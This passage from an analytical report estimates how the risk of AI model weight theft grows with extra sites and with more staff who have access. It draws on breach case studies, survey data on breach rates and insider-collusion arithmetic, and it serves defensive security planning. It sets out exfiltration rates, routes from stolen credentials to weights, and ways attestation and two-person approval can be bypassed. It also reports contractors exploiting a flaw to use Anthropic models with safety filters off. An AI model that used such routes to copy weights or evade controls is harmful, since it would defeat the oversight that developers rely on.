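By contrast, Huntress called the ConnectWise intruder's behavior after entry "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate", ITPro reports. The script meant each extra victim took almost no effort, and an intruder who expects to lose a credential within days has little reason to protect it. The intruder could reach only organizations that had approved the program. Huntress saw a separate wave of attempts against 16 organizations in fields such as national security and critical minerals, which failed mostly because the targets didn't use ConnectWise.

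The SolarWinds hackers had to put much more effort into each victim. The infected update gave them only a foothold, and they had to work their way through each network separately. Few groups have enough skilled people to do that 18,000 times. Automating more of the work would reduce the number of people needed, so future attackers may break into a larger share of the systems they can reach.

Most of these campaigns ended because they were detected, before the intruders had used all the access they had. Detection was quick at ConnectWise, where an automated sweep from an unusual address was easy to spot. It took longer at SolarWinds because the hackers chose their victims and avoided drawing attention.

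The share of customers entered is a poor guide to a leading AI company's risk, because intruders choose their targets. If an intruder can open a million accounts and enters 22, an average customer has a very small chance of being chosen. The US Commerce Secretary's chance was higher, as it would be for a company whose weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. For such a company, the first question is whether the intruder could reach it at all.

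Under the same rule, a thief with a key to twelve sites holding the same model would enter only one, because the other eleven copies add nothing once the thief has the first. Investigators who found that break-in might conclude that only one site was exposed, even though the key opened all twelve.

### Would these intruders have reached model weights?

Emails, client records and tokens are small, and a login is usually enough to read them. Model weights are much larger, which protects them much better against a quick theft than a slow one. If the State Department's 60,000 emails averaged 100 kilobytes, they would take up 6 gigabytes, about one three-hundredth of a two-terabyte model. To move that model during ConnectWise's 141-minute sweep, a thief would need a steady 1.9 gigabits per second, which ought to stand out in a company that watches its outgoing traffic. Over the six weeks that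 the espionage group had at Microsoft, 4.4 megabits per second would be enough, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream.

Whether a thief could reach the weight files depends on what each key opened. The Entra ID flaw would have been the most dangerous if the organizations within reach had included an AI developer. An attacker acting as a full administrator could have granted themselves rights over anything the organization kept in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including stored weights. These changes would have left audit records, but someone would have had to recognize the records as false to detect the attack.

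ConnectWise's program mainly gave access to mail, files and chats, but in the tenants where a ConnectWise program became a full administrator, the intruder could have taken the same path into Azure. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies' secrets at risk* reports that the failed attempts against the 16 selected organizations included Azure Resource Manager, the interface that controls resources in that cloud. These intruders therefore probably wanted more than email. A large AI developer is unlikely to use a backup product aimed at small businesses, but one of its contractors might.

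The SolarWinds hackers could have reached weights wherever Orion ran on a network with access to the servers that held them. Hugging Face's business is storing models, and the attacker there had credentials for several internal clusters. At least some private models may have been within reach, although the company reported no theft of them. The clearest case in which intruders of this kind took anything resembling weights is Fireworks, which lost "incomplete models".

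None of these stolen credentials would have led directly to model weights. The Microsoft signing key opened mailboxes. The Board found that the group could also have used that key on other applications that trusted its signature, but these wouldn't automatically include a developer's storage. The Drift tokens opened client records, and the Snowflake passwords opened databases. All of these could still have led to weights in two steps, because people paste passwords into emails and support requests, and the Drift intruders were searching for the kind of Amazon key that opens cloud storage.

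Releasing the decryption key separately, and only after attestation, would have changed several of these answers, because a thief with an ordinary login would have gotten only an encrypted file. This would have stopped someone who found an Amazon storage key in the Drift data. It would have worked against the Entra ID flaw only if the key service had its own administrators, whose logins didn't depend on Entra ID. Otherwise the false administrator could have added their own program to the approved list and requested the key. An intruder could also get around the check by extracting the attestation key from a chip, but that takes physical access, which none of these intruders had.

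Attestation gives less protection against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, because it establishes that a chip runs the approved software, and the infected Orion updates were approved software with a valid signature. If hackers hid a back door in the program that serves a model, the key service would release the key as usual and the back door could read the decrypted weights. AI companies depend on a lot of outside code that could carry a back door. Malicious releases of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many different AI models, may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations (Ofonagoro, 2026, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*), though intruders may have entered far fewer of them.

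Weights are also harder to protect because fewer organizations are in a position to notice a theft. In both the Microsoft and SolarWinds intrusions, a customer noticed before the supplier did. As an illustration, if 4% of organizations keep and study the logs that would expose an intruder, an intruder who enters 22 organizations has a 59% chance of being noticed by at least one (1 − 0.96²²). An intruder who enters only one has a 4% chance of being noticed. A weight thief needs to enter only one organization, so the developer and its cloud provider can't count on somebody else to detect the theft.

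### Why the known cases don't give a yearly rate

The table includes only cases that were detected and made public. The State Department found the Microsoft intrusion through logs that few, if any, of the other victims had bought. Without them, the group might have continued for much longer, and the case might be missing from the record. The Board also notes that cloud companies don't always publish flaws in their own infrastructure when customers have nothing to fix. Outside researchers therefore can't tell how many flaws like Mollema's the companies have quietly fixed, or how many an attacker found first.

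Some kinds of theft are also more likely to become public. When one credential opens the systems of 300 companies, there are 300 possible witnesses and many news reports, while a technician's sale of one disk may have no witnesses and receive no coverage. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves break into the shared layer of various companies 10 times and steal something through a single site 100 times, and that the public learns of half the first group but only 5% of the second. The public record then contains five cases of each kind. If each company has 12 sites, an analyst relying on that record would estimate that the crossover count, the number of sites at which the two kinds of theft are equally frequent, is 12, when it is actually 1.2. The analyst would therefore expect the first few new sites to add little risk, when they would in fact add most of it.

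Selection bias is even stronger here, because all but one of these cases were chosen because one key or one piece of software opened many systems. The other is included for contrast. The cases are good evidence that a single theft can expose hundreds of organizations within hours, including customers who did nothing wrong. They don't show how often this happens compared with thefts from single buildings, because a search for shared credentials wouldn't find those thefts.

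A yearly rate would also need a denominator, the number of companies that held such keys and how many years they held them. Nobody has published one. If the four thefts of a shared key, token, credential or update in the table (SolarWinds, Microsoft, Drift and ConnectWise) were the only ones in the seven years from 2020 to 2026, and 100 companies held keys of comparable reach, the rate would be 0.6% per company per year. With 10,000 companies, it would be 0.006%. The cases are equally consistent with both figures, and undetected thefts would raise either one. Estimating the frequency requires a population counted beforehand, including organizations that had no breach.

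## How breach frequency grows with the size of an organization

Governments and researchers have surveyed random samples of companies and compiled larger databases of incidents, many of which record the size of each organization. These data can show whether organizations with more staff, computers and buildings have proportionally more breaches, though they don't measure the theft of model weights.

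### The scaling exponent

Suppose that breach frequency f depends on size s as a power:

f = k·s^a

Here k is a constant and a is the *scaling exponent*. If a is 1, an organization ten times as large has ten times as many breaches, as it would if every copy were a separate risk. If a is near 0, size makes almost no difference. For two organizations, or two groups of them,

a = ln(f₂/f₁) / ln(s₂/s₁)

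If organizations ten times the size have twice the breaches, the exponent a is ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.30. A company that goes from 3 sites to 12 would multiply its hazard by 4^a, which is 1.5 if a is 0.3, 2.3 if a is 0.6 and 4 if a is 1.

The additive model H = c + Kh, with a shared hazard c and a hazard h for each site, has an exponent too. If K grows by 1%, H grows by Kh/(c + Kh) percent, so

a = Kh / (c + Kh) = K / (K + K*)

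The exponent is therefore the share of the hazard that comes from the individual sites. With the earlier invented figures of 2% for c and 0.2% for h, the exponent is 0.23 at 3 sites and 0.55 at 12. If a company with ten sites had an exponent of 0.3, its crossover count K* would be about 23.

Surveys usually give the share P of organizations that had at least one incident in a year. The calculations below first convert P to a hazard, −ln(1 − P).

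### The British government's survey

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office survey businesses every year. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* explains that random sampling is meant to make the results represent businesses of every size, including the small ones that many industry surveys leave out.

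| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses interviewed | 1,154 | 507 | 296 | 155 |
| Any breach or attack in 12 months | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| At least one cyber crime in 12 months | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

Calculating an exponent also requires assuming a typical size for each band. If a micro business has 3 staff and a large one has 1,000, the exponent is 0.13 for any breach or attack and 0.22 for cyber crime. The cyber crime exponent rises to 0.25 if the large business has 500 staff and falls to 0.17 if it has 5,000.

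Both measures include incidents far less serious than a major theft. "Any breach or attack" includes failed attempts, and a business counts as a target of phishing if its staff merely receive a fraudulent email. Of the businesses that reported a breach or attack, 51% had experienced only phishing. The definition of cyber crime is narrower, but it still covers a phishing email if somebody opened its attachment or if it was aimed at that particular business. Without phishing, the share of businesses that were victims of a cyber crime falls from 19% to 3%.

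For crimes other than phishing, the rate was 6% among large businesses and 3% overall. Most businesses are micro businesses, so the overall rate approximates theirs, which gives an exponent of about 0.12. A year earlier the rates were 15% and 4%, for an exponent of 0.24. The sample had only 155 large businesses, and 6% of them is about nine, so some of the drop from 15% may be chance.

A few categories are closer to what a weight thief would do. Large businesses were more likely than businesses overall to report that outsiders had accessed their files or networks (3% against 1%), that staff had done so without permission (6% against 1%) and that criminals had targeted them with ransomware (7% against 1%). These figures give exponents of about 0.2 to 0.35, but the estimates are very rough because a rounded 1% can mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%.

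DSIT found a mean of 19 crimes per victim, or about 3.6 per business, because 5% of victims had suffered 100 or more. If crimes occurred independently, a victim rate of 19% would mean only about 0.21 crimes per business. If large victims suffer more crimes each than small victims, the exponent for the number of crimes is higher than 0.22.

### Incidents by revenue

The largest body of evidence is the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which compares companies in six revenue tiers. It covers 2008 to 2024 and draws on a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents, compiled from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and other public sources. Cyentia is a research company, and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsored the study.

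| Annual revenue | Incidents relative to the number of firms | Chance of at least one incident, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 77 | 2.49 |
| More than $100 billion | 620 | 3.46 |

The top and bottom revenue tiers are open-ended, so the middle four give the safest calculation. From the second tier to the fifth, revenue grows about a thousandfold. Incidents per firm grow 37-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.52. The chance of at least one incident grows only 3.7-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.2.

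Both columns come from the same incidents, but they differ for two reasons. The middle column counts every incident, while the right-hand column, which gives probabilities, counts a company at most once a year. The columns also use different denominators, which probably explains more of the gap. For the middle column, Cyentia Institute divided by the number of firms in each tier, according to the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet. For the right-hand column, it divided by the number of organizations already in the incident database, because nobody knows how many exist worldwide.

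Counting only companies that have been in the database can make the exponent much smaller. For example, suppose there are 100 giant companies and 10,000 small ones, each a thousandth of a giant's size. All the giants have been in the database at some time, but only 500 of the small companies have. In one year, 20 giants and 50 small companies have an incident, and all 50 of those small companies are in the database. Among all companies, the incident rate is 20% for giants and 0.5% for small companies, so the exponent relating rate to size is 0.53. Among companies in the database, the rates are 20% and 10%, and the exponent is 0.10.

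Cyentia Institute defends the smaller denominator by arguing that organizations prone to future incidents have probably had one before, so the result is a cautious estimate for a company assessing its own risk. But the smaller denominator is a poor basis for an exponent, because it excludes far more small companies than large ones. The exponent of 0.52 better describes how reported incidents vary with size.

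That exponent has also fallen over time. Around 2009, incidents relative to the number of firms were 1.6 in the second tier and 530 in the fifth, which gives an exponent of 0.84. Since then, the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for companies with less than $100 million in revenue and has fallen for those with more than $100 billion. Cyentia Institute can only speculate about the reasons, which might include criminals' preference for easy targets and the larger security budgets of big companies. The drop from 0.84 to 0.52 in fifteen years suggests that the exponent depends on how attackers and defenders behave, and it could change again as attacks become cheaper.

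### A published exponent, and the evidence from hospitals

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, combined two databases to study 619 breaches between January 2007 and April 2015, each of which exposed more than 50,000 personal records. They estimated that both the frequency and the severity of breaches grew with an organization's size to the power 0.6. At that rate, an organization ten times as large would have about four times as many large breaches.

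The measure of size is market capitalization, the total value of a company's shares, which stands in for the number of points where an attacker could extract data and for the amount and value of that data. But a company can double in value without adding a server. The threshold of 50,000 records probably raises the exponent too, because a company that holds only 10,000 records can't have a breach of that size, however often attackers break in.

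*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) found that the risk of extreme breaches grows with the size of an organization's largest sub-unit. A retailer that divides its customer records among ten subsidiaries limits what a thief can take from one of them, but a company that serves the same model from twelve sites could lose the whole model through any one site.

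Hospitals are a useful comparison because US law requires them to report any breach affecting at least 500 patients, and because their size is easy to measure in beds. *Data Breach Locations, Types, and Associated Characteristics Among US Hospitals* (2018) examines 215 such breaches at 185 hospitals between 2009 and 2016. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of a breach at hospitals with fewer than 100 beds were 0.3 times the odds at hospitals with 400 or more (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6). At hospitals with 100 to 399 beds, they were 0.6 times the odds at the largest hospitals.

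If we again assume that a small hospital has 50 beds and a large one 600, the exponent is 0.48, with a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.65. Teaching status had a stronger influence than size. Teaching hospitals had five times the odds of a breach compared with other hospitals, even after adjustment for size. Many more people probably handle records at a teaching hospital, and more of them come and go.

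Other hospital studies mostly found the same pattern. Researchers led by Ge Bai of Johns Hopkins University found a median of 262 beds at 216 hospitals that had reported breaches and 134 at the rest, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Teaching hospitals, large facilities more prone to data breaches*. Healthcare Dive quotes their conclusion that size and major teaching status were "positively associated with the risk". *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* describes one study of more than 6,000 facilities in which risk rose with the number of beds, but also one by Angst and colleagues in which smaller hospitals were more likely to have a breach.

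The 2018 study also tested whether hospitals that belong to a chain have a different breach risk from independent ones, and found no significant difference. If a hospital's risk is the same inside a chain as outside it, breaches would grow linearly with the number of hospitals in the chain, so a chain of twelve would have about four times as many as a chain of three.

Two features of the study weaken that inference. Most of the breaches were physical, with thefts at 112 hospitals and hacking or similar incidents at only 27. The stolen data was most often on paper or film, which a thief has to visit a building to take. The researchers also excluded breaches reported by "health systems" as a separate category, so a break-in to a chain's central computers may not have been counted. The linear result therefore fits risks tied to individual buildings, and the study could easily have missed risks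 in the shared layer.

| Evidence | Measure of size | Exponent | Risk at four times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, any breach or attack | Staff | 0.13 | 1.2 times |
| DSIT, cyber crime (mostly phishing) | Staff | 0.22 | 1.4 times |
| Cyentia Institute, chance of an incident | Revenue | 0.2 | 1.3 times |
| Cyentia Institute, incidents per firm | Revenue | 0.52 | 2.1 times |
| 2018 hospital study, large breaches | Beds | 0.48 | 1.9 times |
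| Wheatley and colleagues, large breaches | Market value | 0.6 | 2.3 times |

All the exponents lie between 0, where breach frequency does not change with an organization's size, and 1, where it grows in proportion to size. The higher exponents come from publicly reported breaches. The lowest comes from a yes-or-no question to which an organization can answer yes because of a single fraudulent email.

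### Breach counts over time

Trends over time offer another rough check. American organizations held far more data on far more machines in 2015 than in 2005, so if breaches grew in proportion to machines, their number should have risen steeply. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) analyzed the 2,253 breaches with a known number of records on a public list of US breaches kept by a privacy charity, and found that neither frequency nor size had increased over the decade. This held for both malicious breaches and negligent ones, such as the loss of a laptop.

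Better defenses may have offset the growth in machines, so a flat trend doesn't prove that the exponent is near zero. The trend is also not flat in every dataset. Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate of large breaches was stable in the United States from 2007 but rising abroad, and the 2019 paper reports that breaches by outside hackers were becoming more frequent and larger. In Cyentia Institute's database, the number of incidents per quarter rose from about 450 in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024, with a plateau in the mid-2010s.

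Edwards and colleagues found that the number of breaches per day fits a *negative binomial* distribution well and a Poisson distribution very badly. Daily breaches would follow a Poisson distribution if they occurred independently and at one constant rate. A negative binomial distribution has more quiet days and more crowded ones. It can arise when organizations have different breach rates, although companies that delay announcements until a Friday could produce some of the same clustering. If rates differ widely, two organizations of the same size may have very different risks, and an exponent relating breach frequency to size describes only the average.

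### Why size studies can mislead

**Detection and reporting.** DSIT warns that small businesses may report fewer attacks because they have weaker monitoring. If every business suffered the same number of cyber crimes, but large businesses noticed 80% of them and micro businesses 20%, large businesses would appear to suffer four times as many. Over a 333-fold difference in size, that gives an exponent of 0.24, about the same as the survey's cyber crime figures. Poor detection by small businesses could therefore explain all of the measured increase with size.

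Public databases have the same problem. Edwards and colleagues mention surveys in which security professionals estimated that between 60% and 89% of incidents go unreported, but caution that nobody can confirm these figures. If large companies reported 40% of their incidents and small ones 11%, that gap alone would add 0.19 to the measured exponent across a thousandfold difference in size. Correcting for it would lower Cyentia Institute's 0.52 to about 0.33.

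**Severity.** How much breach frequency appears to grow with an organization's size also depends on how severe an incident must be to count. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Insurers supply the claims and buy services from NetDiligence, so both gain when companies worry enough to buy cover. Companies with at least $2 billion in revenue made 2% of all claims, but 56 of the 122 claims (46%) of at least $5 million.

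These are counts of claims, not rates, because NetDiligence doesn't give the number of insured companies of each size. They suggest that the exponent is higher for costly incidents than for all incidents, although a large company's costs are higher for almost any incident. Losing a leading model's weights would be among the costliest incidents, so the exponents for minor attacks are probably a poor guide to how the risk of weight theft grows with size.

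**Saturation.** Once nearly every organization reports an incident, the share that does can hardly rise further. If a company averages 2 incidents a year and one ten times its size averages 20, the true exponent is 1. But 86% of companies like the first and nearly all companies like the second have at least one incident, so comparing these shares directly would give an exponent of 0.06. Converting shares to hazards corrects this only while the shares are well below 100%.

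Saturation is a milder problem for serious breaches. Claims Journal (2020) reported that an earlier Cyentia Institute analysis put the yearly chance of a breach at about 50% for the 250 US firms with the highest revenue and 2% for small and mid-sized companies. If typical revenues in the two groups were $50 billion and $10 million, the exponent would be 0.38 when calculated from these percentages and 0.42 when calculated from the corresponding hazard rates.

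Large companies are more valuable targets, which raises the exponent, but they also spend more on defense, which lowers it. In DSIT's survey, 76% of large businesses had a formal plan for handling incidents, but only 21% of micro businesses did. Spending more on technology doesn't always go with fewer breaches. In *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, hospitals with a breach had about 1.5 times as many beds as the others but spent three times as much on information technology equipment. This could mean that the number of machines matters more than the number of beds, but it could also reflect the type of hospital, since 61% of the observations with a breach came from teaching hospitals, compared with 7% of the rest.

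### Different organizations are not one organization that grows

The studies above compare large organizations with small ones. A company that plans to go from 3 sites to 12 needs to know what happens to its own risk when it adds sites and keeps everything else the same. To see how far apart these can be, suppose that four influences each grow as a power of size. Exposure, meaning the number of places where a thief could get in, has the exponent e. Attractiveness to thieves has t, reporting has r, and the protective effect of defenses has d. Since these influences multiply, their exponents add:

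a = e + t + r − d

In one hypothetical case, e is 1.0, t is 0.2, r is 0.2 and d is 0.9. In another, e is 0.1, t is 0.4, r is 0.2 and d is 0.2. Both give a measured exponent of 0.5, so a study that compares organizations could not distinguish them.

If a company opens nine more sites and leaves its defenses as they are, only its exposure changes, because it doesn't become much more famous or report more of its incidents. Its risk then quadruples in the first world and rises by 15% in the second. If the company in the first world instead strengthens its defenses as much as companies four times its size typically do, the exponent is e − d, or 0.1, and its risk also rises by only 15%. A measured exponent of 0.5 is therefore compatible with almost any increase in risk, and the increase depends partly on what the company spends on defense.

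Cyentia Institute finds that stolen or misused accounts are the most common way into companies of every size, and that their share has been rising sharply at companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Attacks through suppliers and other trusted partners also fall disproportionately on large companies. Both routes can open many systems at once, so much of a large company's extra risk may come from the shared layer and its suppliers rather than from extra buildings. Physical theft has become a smaller share of reported incidents, which the institute attributes partly to encrypted disks. But the reported incidents are mostly thefts of records and money, and a spy who wants one particular file might go to the trouble of a physical theft that an ordinary criminal would avoid.

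Better data would cover the same organizations over many years. For each one, researchers would need the number of sites, software stacks and central administrators in every year, the dates on which sites opened, and a list of incidents showing whether the intruder entered through one site or through something all sites share. They could compare organizations that opened sites with similar ones that did not over the same period. Counts of machines and internet-facing systems would be better measures of size than revenue, because they are closer to what a thief attacks. Wheatley and colleagues point out that academic studies lack such exposure data but that insurers can ask their clients for it. Chains of hospitals, banks and shops could also be studied this way, because they have opened and closed hundreds of sites while keeping central computer systems.

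Measuring how breach frequency changes as companies add sites takes data from many companies. Suppose a serious breach happens at 5% of companies a year, and adding nine sites multiplies that rate by 1.7, as in the additive model with a crossover at ten sites. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need to observe about 120 breaches, which would take roughly 900 company-years before the expansion and 900 after it. The few companies with leading AI models can't supply that much data.

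AI companies could supply records of failed attempts, which are much more common than successful thefts. Wheatley and colleagues recommend that companies learn from near misses, as the nuclear industry does. An AI company could record every intrusion that came within one step of the weights, along with its site and route. If such intrusions happened 20 times a year instead of once in twenty years, a company that expanded from 3 sites to 12 could detect a 1.7-fold rise in their frequency within about three years. It would need comparable records for an equal period before the expansion, and it would need to have looked for intrusions equally carefully in both periods.

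## How theft risk grows with the number of people who have access

A company that goes from 3 sites to 12 has to trust more people. Total staff, which several of the studies above used to measure size, is a poor guide to how many people it must trust, because most employees can't reach the weights and some people with access work for other companies. The risk depends on how many people could take a usable copy, and on whether that number rises when a site opens.

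### Which groups grow with each site

The developer's central engineers maintain the serving software, storage and deployment tools for all sites. An engineer with rights over every site could remotely copy the weights from any of them. The number of central engineers depends mostly on how much software they maintain and how many people have to be on call at night. Another site with the same software stack therefore requires hardly any more engineers, though a second stack may require another team.

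Cloud administrators work for the company that rents out the machines. A provider tends to use the same tools across its data centers, so a second site with the same provider gives few new people access. The first site with a new provider extends access to that provider's administrators and sometimes its contractors. RAND cites the 2022 intrusion at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. A criminal group got in through an outside vendor with access to Okta's systems and could then reach 366 companies.

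Every new site needs local technicians, guards and cleaners. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. Most of these people have no login to the servers, but they or someone posing as one of them can get near the machines. In one of RAND's examples, attackers disguised as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at a bank in London.

| Group | What makes it grow | What one person can reach |
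|---|---|---|
| Developer's central engineers | More software stacks, a larger on-call rota | Every site |
| Cloud administrators | More cloud providers | That provider's sites |
| Local technicians, guards and contractors | More sites | One site |

### One thief or two

Suppose n people can each take the weights without help, and each does so within a year with probability q. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one theft has the same form as the formula for separate sites:

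P = 1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ nq

Many companies guard sensitive actions with *two-party authorization*, in which the system carries out a request only after a second person has approved it. A thief then needs an accomplice. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n people, and both members of a particular pair are willing with probability q². For small nq, this gives

P ≈ n²q²/2

The exact probability that two or more people are willing in the same year is P = 1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n−1), which subtracts the probability that nobody is willing and the probability that exactly one person is. The table uses this formula with an invented q of 0.1%.

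| People with access (n) | One person is enough | Two must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

With 100 people, the two-person rule cuts the yearly probability of theft by a factor of about 20. The remaining risk grows roughly with the square of the headcount, so going from 100 people to 200 multiplies it by 3.8, compared with 1.9 without the rule. The rule therefore helps less as more people get access, cutting the risk by a factor of ten at 200 people and 2.4 at 1,000.

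For small q, both results depend almost entirely on the product nq, so halving q lowers the risk about as much as halving the number of people. Screening and attentive colleagues can lower q. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. However, outsiders know less about q than about the other numbers, and the two-person result depends on its square. If q is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the probability for 100 people rises from 0.46% to 3.7%.

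A company can also keep the same number of staff but have them approve each other's requests within smaller groups. Four groups of 50 have a combined probability of 0.47%, compared with 1.7% for a single pool of 200. But people in a small group know each other well, so they may be more likely to approve a colleague's request without reading it.

The same arithmetic applies to local staff. If technicians work only in pairs and can enter only their own building, the risk that a pair colludes to steal the weights grows in proportion to the number of sites, because a technician in Oregon who is willing to steal them cannot help one in Frankfurt.

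### When a second person is easy to find

Two willing strangers may never learn about each other, and asking the wrong colleague would end the attempt, so the two-person formula can overstate the risk. It can also understate it badly. Let ρ be the chance that somebody who sets out to steal the weights obtains the second approval. Then

P ≈ nqρ

If accomplices turn up only by coincidence, ρ is about nq/2, or 5% for 100 people, which gives the earlier formula. If ρ is instead 25% however many people have access, the probability is about 2.5% with 100 people and 5% with 200. This is several times higher than under the earlier formula, and it again grows in proportion to headcount.

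An intelligence service can raise ρ by recruiting both people. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal whom they work for. They can tailor a story to each person's views, for instance by telling an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that their plan will slow it down. Two employees could therefore help the same service for different reasons, without knowing about each other. A service can also train people before they apply for jobs. RAND notes that, because many companies hire by similar criteria, the service can do this long before it chooses a target. A company that hires quickly for nine new sites gives such candidates more openings.

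Hackers who take over an administrator's account have the same rights as the administrator, so q has to include the chance of a stolen login as well as betrayal. The intrusion at LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. If one campaign of fraudulent emails tricks two administrators, the hackers can give both approvals. Hardware security keys make this harder, but an intruder who controls the login system might forge any approval, so that risk belongs in the shared layer.

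An honest approver can also let a theft through. If a colleague has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of approving a malicious request without checking it, the risk with 100 people is about 1% a year, twice the risk from coincidental pairs. The chance of an unchecked approval could grow with the number of sites. A company that releases 20 model versions a year, also an invented figure, makes 60 authorized copies a year with 3 sites and 240 with 12, so a false request for one more copy would look more ordinary with 12 sites.

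RAND advises that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each new full copy of the weights, and that the company fix the number of copies in advance. An extra copy would then stand out, however many sites there are. RAND also warns that nobody should be able to bypass approval, either with a button that forces a change through or by opening the files directly. Such buttons tend to exist because engineers like to have them when the service fails at night.

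### What the two-person rule does to the crossover count

The earlier example of an exact duplicate used an invented hazard of 0.1% per site for local staff. That is small compared with the 10% contributed by 100 central engineers who can each act alone with a q of 0.1%. Going from 3 sites to 12 raises the total hazard from 10.3% to 11.2%. The crossover count is 100 sites, where the sites' combined hazard equals that of the shared layer.

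If the company then requires two engineers to cooperate, the engineers' hazard drops to about 0.46% and the crossover count to about five sites. The total hazard is 0.76% at 3 sites and 1.66% at 12. The company is much safer at either size, but expanding from 3 sites to 12 now more than doubles its risk instead of raising it by a tenth. If recruiters or careless approvers keep ρ at 25%, the engineers' hazard is 2.5% and the crossover count is 25 sites.

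A company that has controlled its central engineers well should therefore worry more about each new site than a company that hasn't. Any estimate of how much a new site adds to the risk of theft depends on how well the company has controlled those engineers.

### How many people RAND would allow

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should make a serious effort to reduce it. They disagreed about how far to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

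On the invented figures above, cutting access from 100 people to 20 lowers the yearly probability of theft from 9.5% to 2.0% if one person is enough, and from 0.46% to 0.02% if two are needed. The experts who wanted few people to have access have a strong case if a company lacks a reliable two-person rule. If it has one, the cut lowers the probability by less than half a percentage point, and whether that is worth the lost productivity depends on how much one trusts the assumption of independence used to calculate the 0.46%.

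For SL3, the level meant to stop insiders and organized crime, RAND settled on different limits for different kinds of access:

- Up to 100 people may run their own programs on the weights, through a connection that strictly limits how much data comes out.
- Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- Up to 20 may make copies.

These limits apply to the whole organization, so a company that opens nine more sites would have to run them without giving more people these rights. RAND also wants third-party services to have no access to the weights, which is a hard condition to meet for a company whose model runs on another company's cloud. Two years later, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) listed 262 controls for reaching the level, which a company could introduce within six to twelve months.

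### What Anthropic promises about insiders

Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose commitments grow stricter as the company's models become more capable. In October 2024 it published plans to end permanent, high-privilege access to model weights. Staff would get temporary access after giving a reason, confirming their identity with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. The plans didn't state how many people could get this access. When Anthropic activated the stricter ASL-3 level in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls.

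That same month, Anthropic narrowed the protection it promised under ASL-3. Version 2.2 of its policy required ASL-3 to protect weights against criminal groups, corporate espionage and "basic" insiders, but not against "sophisticated" insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. These are the people counted by n in the formulas above. The exclusion didn't remove the two-party rule, but Anthropic no longer promised a high degree of protection against the people the rule constrains. Anthropic replaced this version with a complete rewrite in February 2026.

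The exclusion also left unclear who counts as an insider. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that the term covers Anthropic's staff but not the employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centers hold Anthropic's weights. He guessed that the narrower reading covers 50 to 100 people and the broader one 2,000 to 3,000. An Anthropic employee replied that he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorized access, and that more people had access inside the company than outside it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it does elsewhere.

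Neither of Habryka's guesses can be used directly in the formulas, because the people differ in what they can do. Someone with authorized access may need only one approval, while a technician at a cloud company may first have to get past the hardware's protections. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon's own administrators have no way to reach customers' data on its Nitro servers, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in that design. Habryka answered that unlimited physical access to a machine makes such protections much weaker.

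His main worry was that an executive at a cloud company might order a team to take a competitor's weights. The team could alter access logs and reroute machines together, and a rule requiring two people would hardly slow it down. In the notation above, ρ would be close to 1. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three companies would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year. The Anthropic employee doubted that executives would agree to it, at least with AI systems of current ability, and another participant in the discussion thought the criminal penalties made it almost inconceivable. The 6% is one person's guess, but even a tenth of it would exceed the 0.46% that the two-person formula gives for 100 engineers.

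Using contracting firms extends access to people whom the developer doesn't choose and may not be able to count. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. A few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models for purposes outside their work. Their access included Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They didn't take any weights. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of an outside tip, but it had been open for several weeks.

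## Host-country law and physical access at new sites

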